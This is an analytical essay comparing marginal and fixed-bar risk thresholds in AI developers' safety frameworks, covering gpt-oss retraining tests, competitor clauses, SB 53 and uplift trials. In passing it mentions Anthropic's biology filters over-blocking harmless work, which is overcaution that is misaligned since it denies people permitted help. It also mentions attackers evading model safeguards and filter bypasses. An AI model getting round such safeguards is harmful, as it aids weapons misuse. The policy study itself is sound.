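The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss extensively but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They retrained gpt-oss as such an attacker might, then compared it with the three Chinese open-weight models and a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. That version represented the help an attacker might get from the public o3 by evading its safeguards.

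The biology results were as follows.

| Test | Retrained gpt-oss against open-weight models | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | Comparable to Kimi K2 | One point better |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 | Worse |
| Long written answers on biological threats | No clear difference from DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking | Worse |
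| Troubleshooting experiments | Clearly better than all three | Worse |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing | Similar |

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss posed a "minimal marginal risk" over existing open-weight models, but they did not say how large an increase would have been more than minimal. We also don't know how much a five-point difference on a set of biology questions would change attackers' chances of success, so we cannot use the results to calculate *p* − *b* in the formula above.

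#### An uneven comparison

OpenAI did not retrain the rival models or give them all the same tools, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this led them to underestimate the worst those models could do. Retraining would probably have raised the rivals' scores too, so the measured lead of the retrained gpt-oss is too large. In this respect, the study was stricter on OpenAI's own model than an equal comparison would have been.

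The researchers also compared gpt-oss as released, without browsing, with the other open models as released. On most tests at least one of the others scored about as well. This comparison is more even, but it does not show how the models would compare if an attacker retrained all of them. If gpt-oss improved more than the others with the same retraining, its lead could be larger than it appears here.

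The choice of closed model also mattered. By the time of the study, OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, another of its closed products, as High in biology. If the researchers had assumed that attackers could use all of ChatGPT Agent's capabilities, the baseline would have been High, and even an open-weight model at that level might have seemed to add nothing. They instead used o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High, and kept the question about the High level separate from the comparison.

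#### What outside reviewers could check

METR reviewed OpenAI's methods before the release and published its account in October 2025. OpenAI limited the review to recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting 9, including at least part of each of the 6 that METR considered most urgent. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights, so its review is not an endorsement of the marginal argument. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider better-resourced actors, such as a biology company that might retrain the model heavily for its own purposes and then publish the result.

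METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for the High level, such as which expert scores a model would have to exceed. When METR raised this again, OpenAI said it had fixed thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them or its reasons for them. The omission matters because o3 had already beaten experts on three of the four biology tests that METR discussed, and an outsider cannot tell how much better a model would have to do on the fourth, ProtocolQA, before OpenAI rated it High.

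The marginal comparison has the practical advantage that outsiders can check it. Anyone with enough computing power can download gpt-oss and competing open-weight models and run them on the same public tests. OpenAI has not published its absolute threshold, so nobody outside the company can check a score against it. OpenAI could fix this by publishing the criteria, so the weakness is not inherent in absolute thresholds.

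### When two similar models exist

One objection to Meta's definition of "uniquely enable" is that two equally dangerous models can prevent each other from counting as critical. Suppose Meta and a rival each have a model that would let a small group produce a known biological weapon. If either model were unavailable, the group could use the other, so neither is critical under the definition, even if the attack was impossible before the two models existed. From then on, hardly any model could be critical unless it enabled something that neither of them can do.

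Courts have dealt with a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause his cancer. Each mining company could argue that he would have fallen ill without its contribution. Some legal systems hold all of them liable anyway, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for a harm they caused together.

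Other parts of Meta's 2025 framework had a similar effect. The framework covered only "net new" outcomes, meaning those that nobody could bring about with existing tools and resources. Read literally, this would exclude an outcome once a rival's model made it possible. The glossary also limited "frontier AI" to models that exceed the most advanced ones, although the introduction included models that match them.

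Meta could have answered that a model did not have to be unique to count as high risk, and that it would not release a high-risk model without further safeguards. This answer is good for a model that is clearly better than its rivals but weak for one that equals them, because Meta described uplift studies as comparisons with people who already have "existing AI models", and an equal model would show no uplift in such a study.

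Meta has since dropped most of this wording. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the earlier policy in April 2026, mainly considers whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, meaning that it would be a material factor. Two similar models can both be material factors. An outcome is now "net new" if people could not bring it about without general-purpose AI, so it can still count even if a rival's model already makes it possible. The phrase "uniquely enable" remains in only one of the two routes to a critical rating.

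Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new version more rigorous, and on this point it is. But the definition of an uplift study still includes a comparison group with access to existing AI models. Testers who follow it could reintroduce the moving baseline in their experiments, even though the threshold no longer requires it.

Supporters of comparing with what is already available can argue that the comparison should depend on what the decision-maker controls, without having to defend Meta's old test. A company controls only its own models, so it must take its rivals' models as given. A regulator with authority over two companies can compare a world with both companies' models to a world with neither.

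In the earlier example of models A and B, withdrawing only A prevents no attacks, but withdrawing both lowers a team's chance of success from 6 percent to 2 percent, which would prevent an average of 0.8 attacks per 20 attempts. The principle that a restriction must prevent harm therefore supports restricting both models, but it gives A's developer no reason to restrict A alone.

This difference may have been central to a dispute in 2026. *Pulling the Plug*, a newsletter by heeki, reports that the US government ordered Anthropic to withdraw a model after learning of a possible way around its safeguards. Anthropic complied but objected because it had found that other companies' public models already offered the same capability. The objection has some force as an argument against acting on one model alone, but much less if the government could have imposed the same requirement on the other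 companies.

A regulator cannot do the same with an open-weight model, so if one gives a 6 percent chance, that chance remains even if every company cooperates. The case for a moving baseline is therefore strongest when the baseline contains only open-weight models and other things nobody can take back. This argument does not excuse the developer who released such a model.

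## The case for a fixed bar

Supporters of a fixed bar care about how many attacks people should expect once all the models are out, whereas the argument from availability is based on how many attacks withholding one model would prevent. In the earlier example of five releases, a novice team's chance of success rose from 2 percent to 9.5 percent. If 20 teams try over ten years, the expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.4 to 1.9. Each release accounts for only 0.3 of an attack, but potential victims face the risk from all 1.9, regardless of how much each developer contributed.

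A marginal threshold limits how much each new model can add to the danger, but it doesn't limit the total. Suppose an environmental agency let each new factory make a river slightly dirtier than it was on the day the factory applied. Every factory could obey the rule while the river became poisonous. A limit on the total pollution in the river would eventually stop new discharges, and supporters of a fixed bar want a similar limit on what people can do with AI. A marginal threshold still has some value because it prevents sudden jumps and may give defenders time to prepare, but it lets the danger keep rising if they don't use that time.

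A moving baseline can also make bad expectations come true. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies count the risk they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Suppose two companies have each finished a model that gives novices a 6 percent chance of success. Each expects the other to release, concludes that its own model will add no risk, and releases, which makes the other's forecast correct.

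A company can plan ahead for a fixed bar. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI executives expected upcoming models to reach the high-risk level for biology soon, and the company was increasing its safety testing in preparation. OpenAI could base that forecast on the progress of its own models. To forecast when a model would cross a marginal threshold, it would also have had to guess what its rivals would release and when.

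### Safe models, dangerous total

Post-AI baselines include other current models. Alaga and Chen's main objection to them, in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, is that each model may look incrementally safe while the combined risk builds to an unacceptable level. This can happen even if every developer's report is accurate about its own model.

They recommend that developers state which baseline they use, become more transparent about risk factors, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it is unacceptably high. Stating the baseline takes almost no effort. A developer could report two figures, for example that a model adds nothing to the best available tools but 4 points to those of 2023. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* supports something similar, since it accepts comparisons with other language models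 as long as they are not the only ones. Reporting both figures would not stop any release, but it would let readers see the total risk growing.

Reducing the total is much harder. To tell when it is too high, someone must first set an absolute threshold for what is acceptable. Nobody can recall open-weight models, so even if all developers cooperated, they would have to rely largely on better defences. Defences take time to build, so preparation has to begin well before the total reaches the limit.

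### The careless laboratory

The blogger who objected to developers "taking smaller steps" also compares them to a virus laboratory with security so poor that each month it has a 1 percent chance of starting a pandemic. Its director then learns that another laboratory is just as careless. The blogger argues that this obviously does not make the first laboratory's conduct acceptable. In the blogger's view, "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a fair excuse, but not for putting everybody's lives at risk. Williams and colleagues, in a similar example from aviation, find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths.

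The blogger objects mainly to accepting marginal risk as a policy concept, and less to any one person's reasons for working at an AI company. On this view, developers should coordinate to avoid building systems with unacceptable risks, and a rule that assumes everyone else will be reckless works against that.

The blogger also argued that each leading developer's marginal risk should be roughly a third to a tenth of the total, since there are between three and ten such developers, depending on how one counts. If the total is a serious risk of human extinction, the blogger reasoned, a tenth of it is still far too much. A commenter replied with the three-developer example described earlier, in which the third developer adds only about 1/31 of the total. The blogger conceded that the estimate was too simple and works better when the risks are small.

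A short calculation bears this out. If each of three developers independently has a chance *q* of causing a catastrophe, the third one's share of the total is

*q*(1 − *q*)² ÷ (1 − (1 − *q*)³).

With *q* at 1 percent, the third developer's share is almost exactly a third. With *q* at 50 percent, it is a seventh, because the other two would probably cause the catastrophe anyway. The blogger added that the developers' risks are not independent, since they all use similar technology, and that more developers may mean fiercer competition and so more risk-taking. Correlated risks lower the third developer's share, while greater risk-taking through competition would raise it.

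This exchange is mostly about accidents and loss of control, where each additional developer adds another chance of something going wrong, as in the laboratory example. One such laboratory has about an 11 percent chance of starting a pandemic within a year, and two have about a 21 percent chance, so the second adds nearly as much as the first. Weapons uplift is different because an attacker who already has one model gains little from another that is equally good. The analogy therefore doesn't refute the argument from availability where that argument is strongest. The point about coordination does apply to weapons, because two companies with equally dangerous models can each cite the other as a reason to continue, whereas a fixed bar puts the same obligation on both.

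### The bars now in use

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (effective July 2026), and *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) contain thresholds that other AI models affect little or not at all. The table shows what each compares a model with, and also includes two company thresholds that don't specify the comparison.

| Rule | Who receives the help | Comparison |
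|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High level for biology and chemistry | Novices making known threats | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, High level for cyber | Attackers in general | "Existing bottlenecks", with no year |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-funded, skilled team | The best AI models of 2023 |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | None stated |
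| State of California, catastrophic risk | Anyone | Public sources other than foundation models, with no year |

OpenAI's reference year is 2021, the year before it released ChatGPT, so the comparison leaves out modern chatbots. By this standard, a new model that only equals its rivals can still give a novice a lot of help. OpenAI kept this wording in the governance framework it published in May 2026.

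OpenAI also refers to 2021 in its test for which dangers to track. A danger must be "net new", meaning that people could not bring it about without the most advanced AI, using only existing tools such as those of 2021. A competitor's new model therefore cannot remove a danger from the list.

OpenAI's cyber threshold is less fixed. A model is rated High if it removes "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale cyberattacks, for instance by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. If attackers were already using a rival's model to do this, someone could argue that the bottleneck no longer existed. The standard for "reasonably hardened" will also change as defenders improve their security.

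Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns attacks at least as bad as COVID-19. The threshold is defined for a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading programmes. A model crosses it if the team could use the model to design and deploy a weapon that would "otherwise" require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. A footnote on "otherwise" gives the example of a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. Without the footnote, the first model able to replace the specialist could keep all later models from crossing the threshold, because a team with the first model would no longer need to recruit one.

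The threshold for non-novel weapons has no such footnote. It covers models that can "significantly help" people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain and deploy a weapon with catastrophic potential. In 2023 Anthropic described a similar level of danger by comparison with search engines and textbooks. The current wording could mean help compared with having no AI, or help beyond what other current models offer. If a better open-weight model came out, model A from the earlier examples might still cross the threshold on the first reading, but not on the second. This ambiguity matters less because Anthropic plans to maintain at least its present protections against such weapons whatever other companies do.

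The choice of year is partly a decision about how much help from AI to accept without review. A 2023 baseline already includes the first widely used chatbots, so it sets a higher bar than a 2021 baseline would for the same task. A company can also change the year. If it moved the date from 2023 to 2025 and later to 2027, it would have a moving baseline that lagged by a few years. Anthropic revised its novel-weapons threshold as recently as May 2026, according to its change log, to match more closely the threat it had in mind.

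### California's exclusion

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model could do so, for example, by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition excludes information that the public can already get in a substantially similar form, but only if it is available "from a source other than a foundation model". The law defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data for general use, which includes the large language models behind ordinary chatbots.

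Information can therefore fall outside the definition because it appears in a textbook, but not because a rival's model provides it, even if anyone can download that model for free. The baseline can rise as people publish more books and articles, but other language models don't raise it directly.

The bar could still rise indirectly. If someone posted a chatbot's answers on a public website, a developer could argue that the website, not the chatbot, is the source. A specialised program that only designs proteins may also fall outside the definition of a foundation model, so information from it might count as already available. A developer might also argue that its model did not "materially contribute" to an attack because the attacker had an equally good alternative. The wording of the exclusion suggests that legislators did not want other AI models to serve as an excuse, but it does not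 explicitly rule out this last argument.

The law requires developers with annual revenues above $500 million to choose their own thresholds for identifying catastrophic risks, publish a safety framework, and comply with it. It does not ban models that pose such risks. OpenAI has designated its May 2026 document as its framework under this law, which gives the 2021 baseline some legal weight. OpenAI can still change the baseline, but it must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days.

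The law's coverage is less stable than its definition of risk. It applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and from 2027 a state department must advise every year on whether to update its definition of covered models to keep up with the most advanced ones. If legislators raised the computing threshold, new models trained below it could fall outside the law even if they were as dangerous as models it once covered. The legislature acknowledged part of this problem, finding that models less advanced than the leading ones may pose catastrophic risks in future and require further legislation.

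### Reconstructing an old year

Opponents of fixed-date baselines object that the old conditions become harder to reconstruct each year. Search engines and people's habits have changed. Companies have also retired many of their closed models from 2023, so an outside tester may depend on the developer to keep a copy and share it.

Assessors can estimate the old baseline without recreating it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks a harmful scenario into quantities and first estimates each one for a world without language models, using the frequency of similar events, past cases, incident reports and expert review. It then estimates the same quantities with language models included, and the difference is the added risk.

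Supporters of a fixed bar want to limit the contribution of AI as a whole, which can be measured by comparing attacks with and without AI. Suppose an attack has four independent steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success. The whole attack then succeeds about 6 percent of the time. If AI raises the chance of success at two of the steps to 80 percent, the attack succeeds about 16 percent of the time, so AI has added about 10 percentage points. In real attacks, success at one step often affects the next. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a Bayesian network, which can represent these dependencies, to model scenarios such as a ransomware attack on a small company. It compares a world with no significant use of AI to one in which all the attackers use AI fully.

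The method should work better for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. Criminals have carried out many ransomware attacks and left plenty of data, but few groups have ever tried to build a biological weapon, so estimates for biological weapons depend much more on expert opinion. If experts put the old chance of success at 2 percent when it was really 1 percent, a rule that permits an increase of 2 percentage points will set the limit at 4 percent instead of 3. But the error does not grow with each release if the assessor makes the estimate once and keeps it.

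An assessor can also describe the kind of help that would exceed the 2021 baseline, then test for it. OpenAI's 2026 framework does this to some extent. One of its examples is a model that gives help "similar to direct interactions with subject matter experts" and lets a novice troubleshoot successfully. Testers can look for that kind of help without any tools from 2021.

### When every new model is over the bar

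The other common objection is that all capable models will eventually exceed a fixed bar. This is already happening in cybersecurity, where OpenAI had rated models such as GPT-5.6 Sol as High even before the possible Critical finding of 2026. Once every new model exceeds the bar, the bar no longer separates more dangerous models from less dangerous ones. If exceeding it meant a ban, the rule would end the release of advanced models, and their benefits would be lost.

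Supporters can reply that crossing the bar may trigger safeguards instead, as OpenAI's High level does. Anthropic's protections against non-novel weapons include filters, exemptions for trusted users and rewards for reporting ways around the filters. A bar that every new model exceeds is still useful if it makes these measures a standing requirement, much as every new car must have seat belts.

Developers can also adjust safeguards without moving the bar. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the number of biology requests its model blocked by about 85 percent, because the filters were stopping too much harmless work. Anthropic continued to block work with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology. After the change, the safeguards probably hindered most biologists much less, but they still significantly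 hindered virologists without special access.

A fixed bar needs someone to check that the safeguards it triggers are switched on. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, describes an 11-month gap in safeguards that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. The gap was probably less dangerous than the same failure in the public service would have been, because contractors are easier to identify than anonymous members of the public.

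A fixed bar does become a ban, at least for a while, when no adequate safeguard exists. At the Critical level, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic once had a similar rule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the original version committed the company to pause if those measures were not ready. Anthropic gave up that approach in February 2026, arguing that if one company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

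The reply about safeguards is weakest for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards. A strict rule would let a developer offer a model over the bar through a monitored service, but not publish its weights. Users would lose the benefits of open release, and the rule would do little to stop an attacker who could already run an equally dangerous open-weight model.

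## The case for a fixed bar with exceptions

OpenAI and Anthropic both use fixed thresholds to decide whether a model is dangerous, but their response to a dangerous model can depend on what other companies do. A model that crosses the threshold still counts as dangerous even if a rival releases a more dangerous one, but the safeguards that the threshold triggers may change.

Model A from the earlier examples gives novices a 5 percent chance of success and fails the fixed-date test. Suppose its developer requires filters that cut this to 2 percent before release, and a rival then offers a model with hardly any filters that gives novices a 6 percent chance. A still fails the test, but its developer might relax A's filters until the chance rises to 4 percent, reasoning that attackers will use the rival's model anyway. Under the middle view, the record would show that A is dangerous and that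 its developer weakened the filters because of a rival, whereas under a marginal test it would show only that A adds nothing.

Anthropic bases its version of this view on a collective action problem, in which everyone would be safer if all developers were careful, but a developer that is careful alone falls behind. If one company pauses alone, less careful companies set the pace of development, and the company that paused could lose its ability to do safety research. A company can therefore believe that its model poses a serious risk and still believe holding it back would not make the world safer.

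This argument assumes that rivals will not slow down when a careful company does, an assumption that evidence about the rivals could confirm or refute. It also assumes that the company does more good by continuing to compete than by dropping out. A careless developer could easily believe the same about itself, so outsiders have reason to want some check on who uses the argument and when.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

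The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains a competitor clause. If another leading developer develops or releases a system at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires for its own models. OpenAI's reason is that such a system could raise the baseline risk in the world and limit how far OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. The clause applies only within the same area of risk, so a rival's poorly guarded biology model would not justify relaxing safeguards against cyberattacks.

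OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. A forecast that a rival is about to release a model is not enough. This requirement guards against the self-fulfilling expectations described in the previous section. The framework does not define rigorous confirmation or require anyone outside OpenAI to agree. Confirmation would be much easier for an open-weight model than for a closed one.

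OpenAI must also assess that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". This is a marginal test of safeguards, since it compares the risk if OpenAI keeps them with the risk if it relaxes them. The framework does not quantify "meaningfully". If several companies each relaxed their safeguards by an amount they considered too small to matter, the small increases in risk could add up, as they do under a marginal threshold for models.

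To avoid a race to the bottom, OpenAI must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. If every developer followed such a rule, none could start the race, because the first to lower its safeguards would need a rival whose safeguards were already weaker. But a single developer without the rule could start it, and the others could then all lower their safeguards to slightly above that developer's level. If that developer has published an open-weight model with no effective safeguards, almost any filter is more protective, so only the condition on overall risk would still constrain OpenAI much. If the rival later improved its safeguards, OpenAI would have to keep its own more protective, although the framework sets no deadline for doing so.

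OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the adjustment, which could hurt its reputation and would alert regulators. It must also share information to validate its claim that its safeguards are still stronger, but the framework does not specify who receives it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the new version, lists the other conditions but not the requirement to share information. The decision stays inside the company, where a Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, executives decide and a board committee oversees them. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the day after OpenAI published it.

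OpenAI can also take its rivals into account without using the clause. Before OpenAI releases any model over a threshold, its advisory group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. One factor is "the baseline risk from other deployments", which the group estimates from other companies' models over the same thresholds and public evidence of their safeguards. The framework does not attach the clause's conditions to this step. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but it may redact or summarise it, so readers might not learn that such a comparison was decisive. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore influence a decision without OpenAI announcing an adjustment.

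Under the simpler rule in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds measures that sufficiently reduce the risk. The rule makes no exception for competitors, although OpenAI decides what is acceptable. When OpenAI published this document in May 2026, it still described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026), so that framework's competitor clause presumably remained in force.

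### Anthropic's changing exception

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, had only a narrow exception. According to GovAI, Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless it was stopped, and AI would help with the defence. An ordinary competitor with weaker filters would not have qualified.

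The second version, in October 2024, extended the exception to ordinary competition. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If it did, it would also invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. Anthropic could have used this exception earlier than OpenAI could use its own, because a rival only had to be about to pass a threshold. Anthropic's change log describes the most notable changes in the 2024 version but does not mention this one.

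GovAI points out that the exception, though in a footnote, made all of the policy's commitments conditional in principle. Many people still understood the promise to pause as binding, and GovAI faults Anthropic for not correcting them.

Version 3, which dropped that promise in February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Larger studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic thought this uncertainty made it harder to persuade others to act, and governments had in any case moved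 slowly.

Anthropic also concluded that a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards for the highest levels. It cited a RAND report on preventing theft of model parameters, which describes the strictest security standard as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

GovAI describes a change in Anthropic's default for future safeguards. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. Under the new one, it starts from weaker safeguards and adds stronger ones if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic does not know what its competitors are doing, because it now keeps the weaker safeguards in that case instead of the strong ones. The change did not lower any existing safeguards.

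Under the new policy, Anthropic expects to keep meeting the standard it recommends to the industry for non-novel biological and chemical weapons, whatever other developers do. For novel weapons, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that using or stealing a model would not make attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require protection against theft by states. Anthropic's own plan is more modest. The company will extend its current protections to more uses, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to them.

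### Marginal arguments under version 3.4

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Under version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic must acknowledge in the report when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. The report must also include an analysis, for each threat, of the absolute risk that remains after safeguards.

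Further duties apply if Anthropic finds that the absolute risk from the industry's models is high but justifies going ahead partly because its own contribution is small. It must then:

- compare its current and future models and safeguards with those of competitors;
- explain how the comparison affected its assessment;
- set out any benefits of keeping its models available or developing stronger ones;
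- describe what it did to raise public awareness of the risks and encourage regulation.

Under Anthropic's policy, a company that cites its competitors' behaviour as a reason to proceed must at least report what it has done to change that behaviour, but OpenAI's clause has no equivalent requirement.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve the report. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. If a marginal argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report. The two executives therefore cannot decide alone that competition excuses a risk. But the policy does not define a "major" role, and the board and trust approve a report rather than the release of a particular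 model.

The policy also contains three commitments that depend on how competitors behave.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to | Will it delay its own models? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, if needed, while it believes it has a significant lead |
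| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell | Yes, until it does so |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

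A model is "highly capable" if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, for instance because it could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost. Helping someone build a weapon does not count, so a model could give a skilled team decisive help with a novel biological weapon without triggering either commitment to delay. The commitment to match well-protected competitors also requires strong evidence about every competitor, so it does not apply if even one has poor safeguards or reveals too little about them.

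### Google DeepMind and the EU code

Google DeepMind took a similar position a year before Anthropic's change. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it described some measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little for society unless all relevant developers adopted them. It added that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar measures. This condition is less specific than OpenAI's clause, which requires OpenAI to remain more protective than its rival.

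The European Union's code of practice gives the relief described earlier to models that are about as safe as a reference model, or safer, unless there is reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable. A rival's reckless release could therefore activate OpenAI's clause without qualifying a European developer for this relief.

The code exempts a model from its security requirements if a more capable one can be downloaded. This exemption is closer to a competitor clause, since it applies even if the downloadable model is dangerous. But its justification is narrower than that of OpenAI's clause, because it is that a thief has little reason to steal a model when a more capable one is free. The exemption covers only security, so the developer must still assess how people might misuse its own model.

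### The dispute over version 3

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's commitments do not cover the situation he considers most likely, in which a strong competitor has worse safeguards and Anthropic has no significant lead. He presumes Anthropic would go ahead if it felt its own protections were sufficiently better. OpenAI wrote its clause for this situation, and the clause's conditions at least set a minimum. In April 2026 Anthropic revised its policy to clarify that it might pause even in situations the commitments do not cover, but the current wording, that it would "strongly consider" pausing, still leaves the decision open.

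Mowshowitz's broader complaint is that the policy depends on trusting Anthropic. The company promises to make a strong argument for safety in some circumstances, but it also judges whether the argument is strong. He would not trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI to judge their own arguments. He thinks the old safety levels were meant to constrain Anthropic, or at least make it admit when it had broken a commitment. He welcomes the approval by the board and the trust but would require it for any substantial increase in capability. He accepts that a government with a veto over releases could abuse it, and he knows of no process yet that everyone could trust.

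Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3, argues that the old policy distorted Anthropic's assessments. As GovAI explains, Anthropic had an incentive not to find that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, because that finding could have forced it to pause or adopt very costly safeguards. Karnofsky expects Risk Reports to be more candid because they cannot block a release by themselves. He also doubts that a pause by one company would persuade others to act, since some competitors would see it as an opportunity.

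Any threshold with burdensome consequences, including the fixed bars in the previous section, creates the incentive that Karnofsky describes. Version 3 reduces this incentive by removing the consequence. Another solution would be to keep the consequence and let an independent party decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic considers this premature because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for such reviews. The current policy requires external review only for heavily redacted reports on highly capable models, or when the trust requests it.

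GovAI first reacted rather negatively to version 3 but became more positive after comparing the alternatives. If Anthropic had kept its promise and paused, it would have fallen behind. If it had kept the promise but used the exception, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. GovAI preferred that Anthropic drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks. The worry about incentives also applies to OpenAI's clause, because OpenAI can avoid costly safeguards by concluding that weaker ones would not meaningfully increase the risk.

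GovAI had doubted that Anthropic would really pause, but it still thinks the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning, whereas a report in which Anthropic acknowledges a high risk but justifies deployment will attract less attention. Other companies may also copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency. GovAI argues that if collective action is the real problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. It also suggests some easy commitments that Anthropic could make regardless of its competitors, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. These would hardly slow the company down, so the collective action argument doesn't count against them.

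### Use of the exceptions so far

As of December 2026, no developer appears to have publicly invoked a competitor clause. OpenAI would have to acknowledge using its clause, so outsiders would probably notice. They would find it harder to notice if OpenAI gave some weight to rivals' deployments in its ordinary judgements about safeguards. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses for safety while others continue without strong safeguards, had not yet arisen.

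OpenAI slowed development in the summer of 2026, after the Hugging Face incident and the first signs that its Astra model might be Critical for cyberattacks. It paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It also expanded its monitoring, which it estimated would add roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored activity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* later confirmed the Critical rating and reported that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections.

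These delays are some evidence against the assumption that no leading company will slow down unless its rivals do. But they were short, and OpenAI was partly protecting its own systems. Anthropic thinks one company may be unable to provide some safeguards alone, and those safeguards could require a much longer pause. OpenAI's August announcement included a plan to revise the Preparedness Framework but did not mention the competitor clause.

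## Whether uplift can be measured against a moving baseline

A developer that cites a rival's model as a reason to weaken its own safeguards has to know how much each model helps, and so does an assessor who applies a marginal threshold. Critics of moving baselines doubt that anyone can measure this well enough, while supporters can reply that absolute thresholds are no easier to apply. The most direct evidence comes from uplift trials, which resemble trials of new medicines.

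### How an uplift trial works

Researchers choose participants who resemble the attackers they worry about, such as people without laboratory training or biologists who have never worked on weapons. They cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they assign either a harmless task that needs similar skills or a written plan. They randomly divide the participants into groups, called arms, which differ only in the tools they may use. In the simplest trial, a control arm has the internet and another arm has the internet plus the model. The researchers then compare an outcome they chose in advance, such as the share of each arm that finished the task or the average score of its plans. Ideally, the graders do not know which arm produced the work.

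Researchers can report uplift as a ratio or as a difference in percentage points, and the choice affects how large it seems. The figure of 4.16 that Zhang and colleagues reported for computer-based biology tasks is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer rather than the share of correct answers. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, which is about 3.4 times as high, or 12 points higher. Someone worried about novices might stress the threefold increase, while someone less worried might point out that the novices still got more than four in five answers wrong.

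The ratio of the two arms' scores and the difference between them both have a ceiling that depends on the control arm. If that arm scores *b* on a test with a maximum of 100 percent, the ratio cannot exceed 1 ÷ *b* and the difference cannot exceed 1 − *b*. A control arm at 25 percent allows a ratio of at most 4 and a difference of at most 75 points. At 50 percent, the limits are 2 and 50 points. With a moving baseline, *b* rises as other models improve, so a threshold stated as a ratio can become impossible to cross on the same test, however good the new model is.

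### The largest laboratory trial

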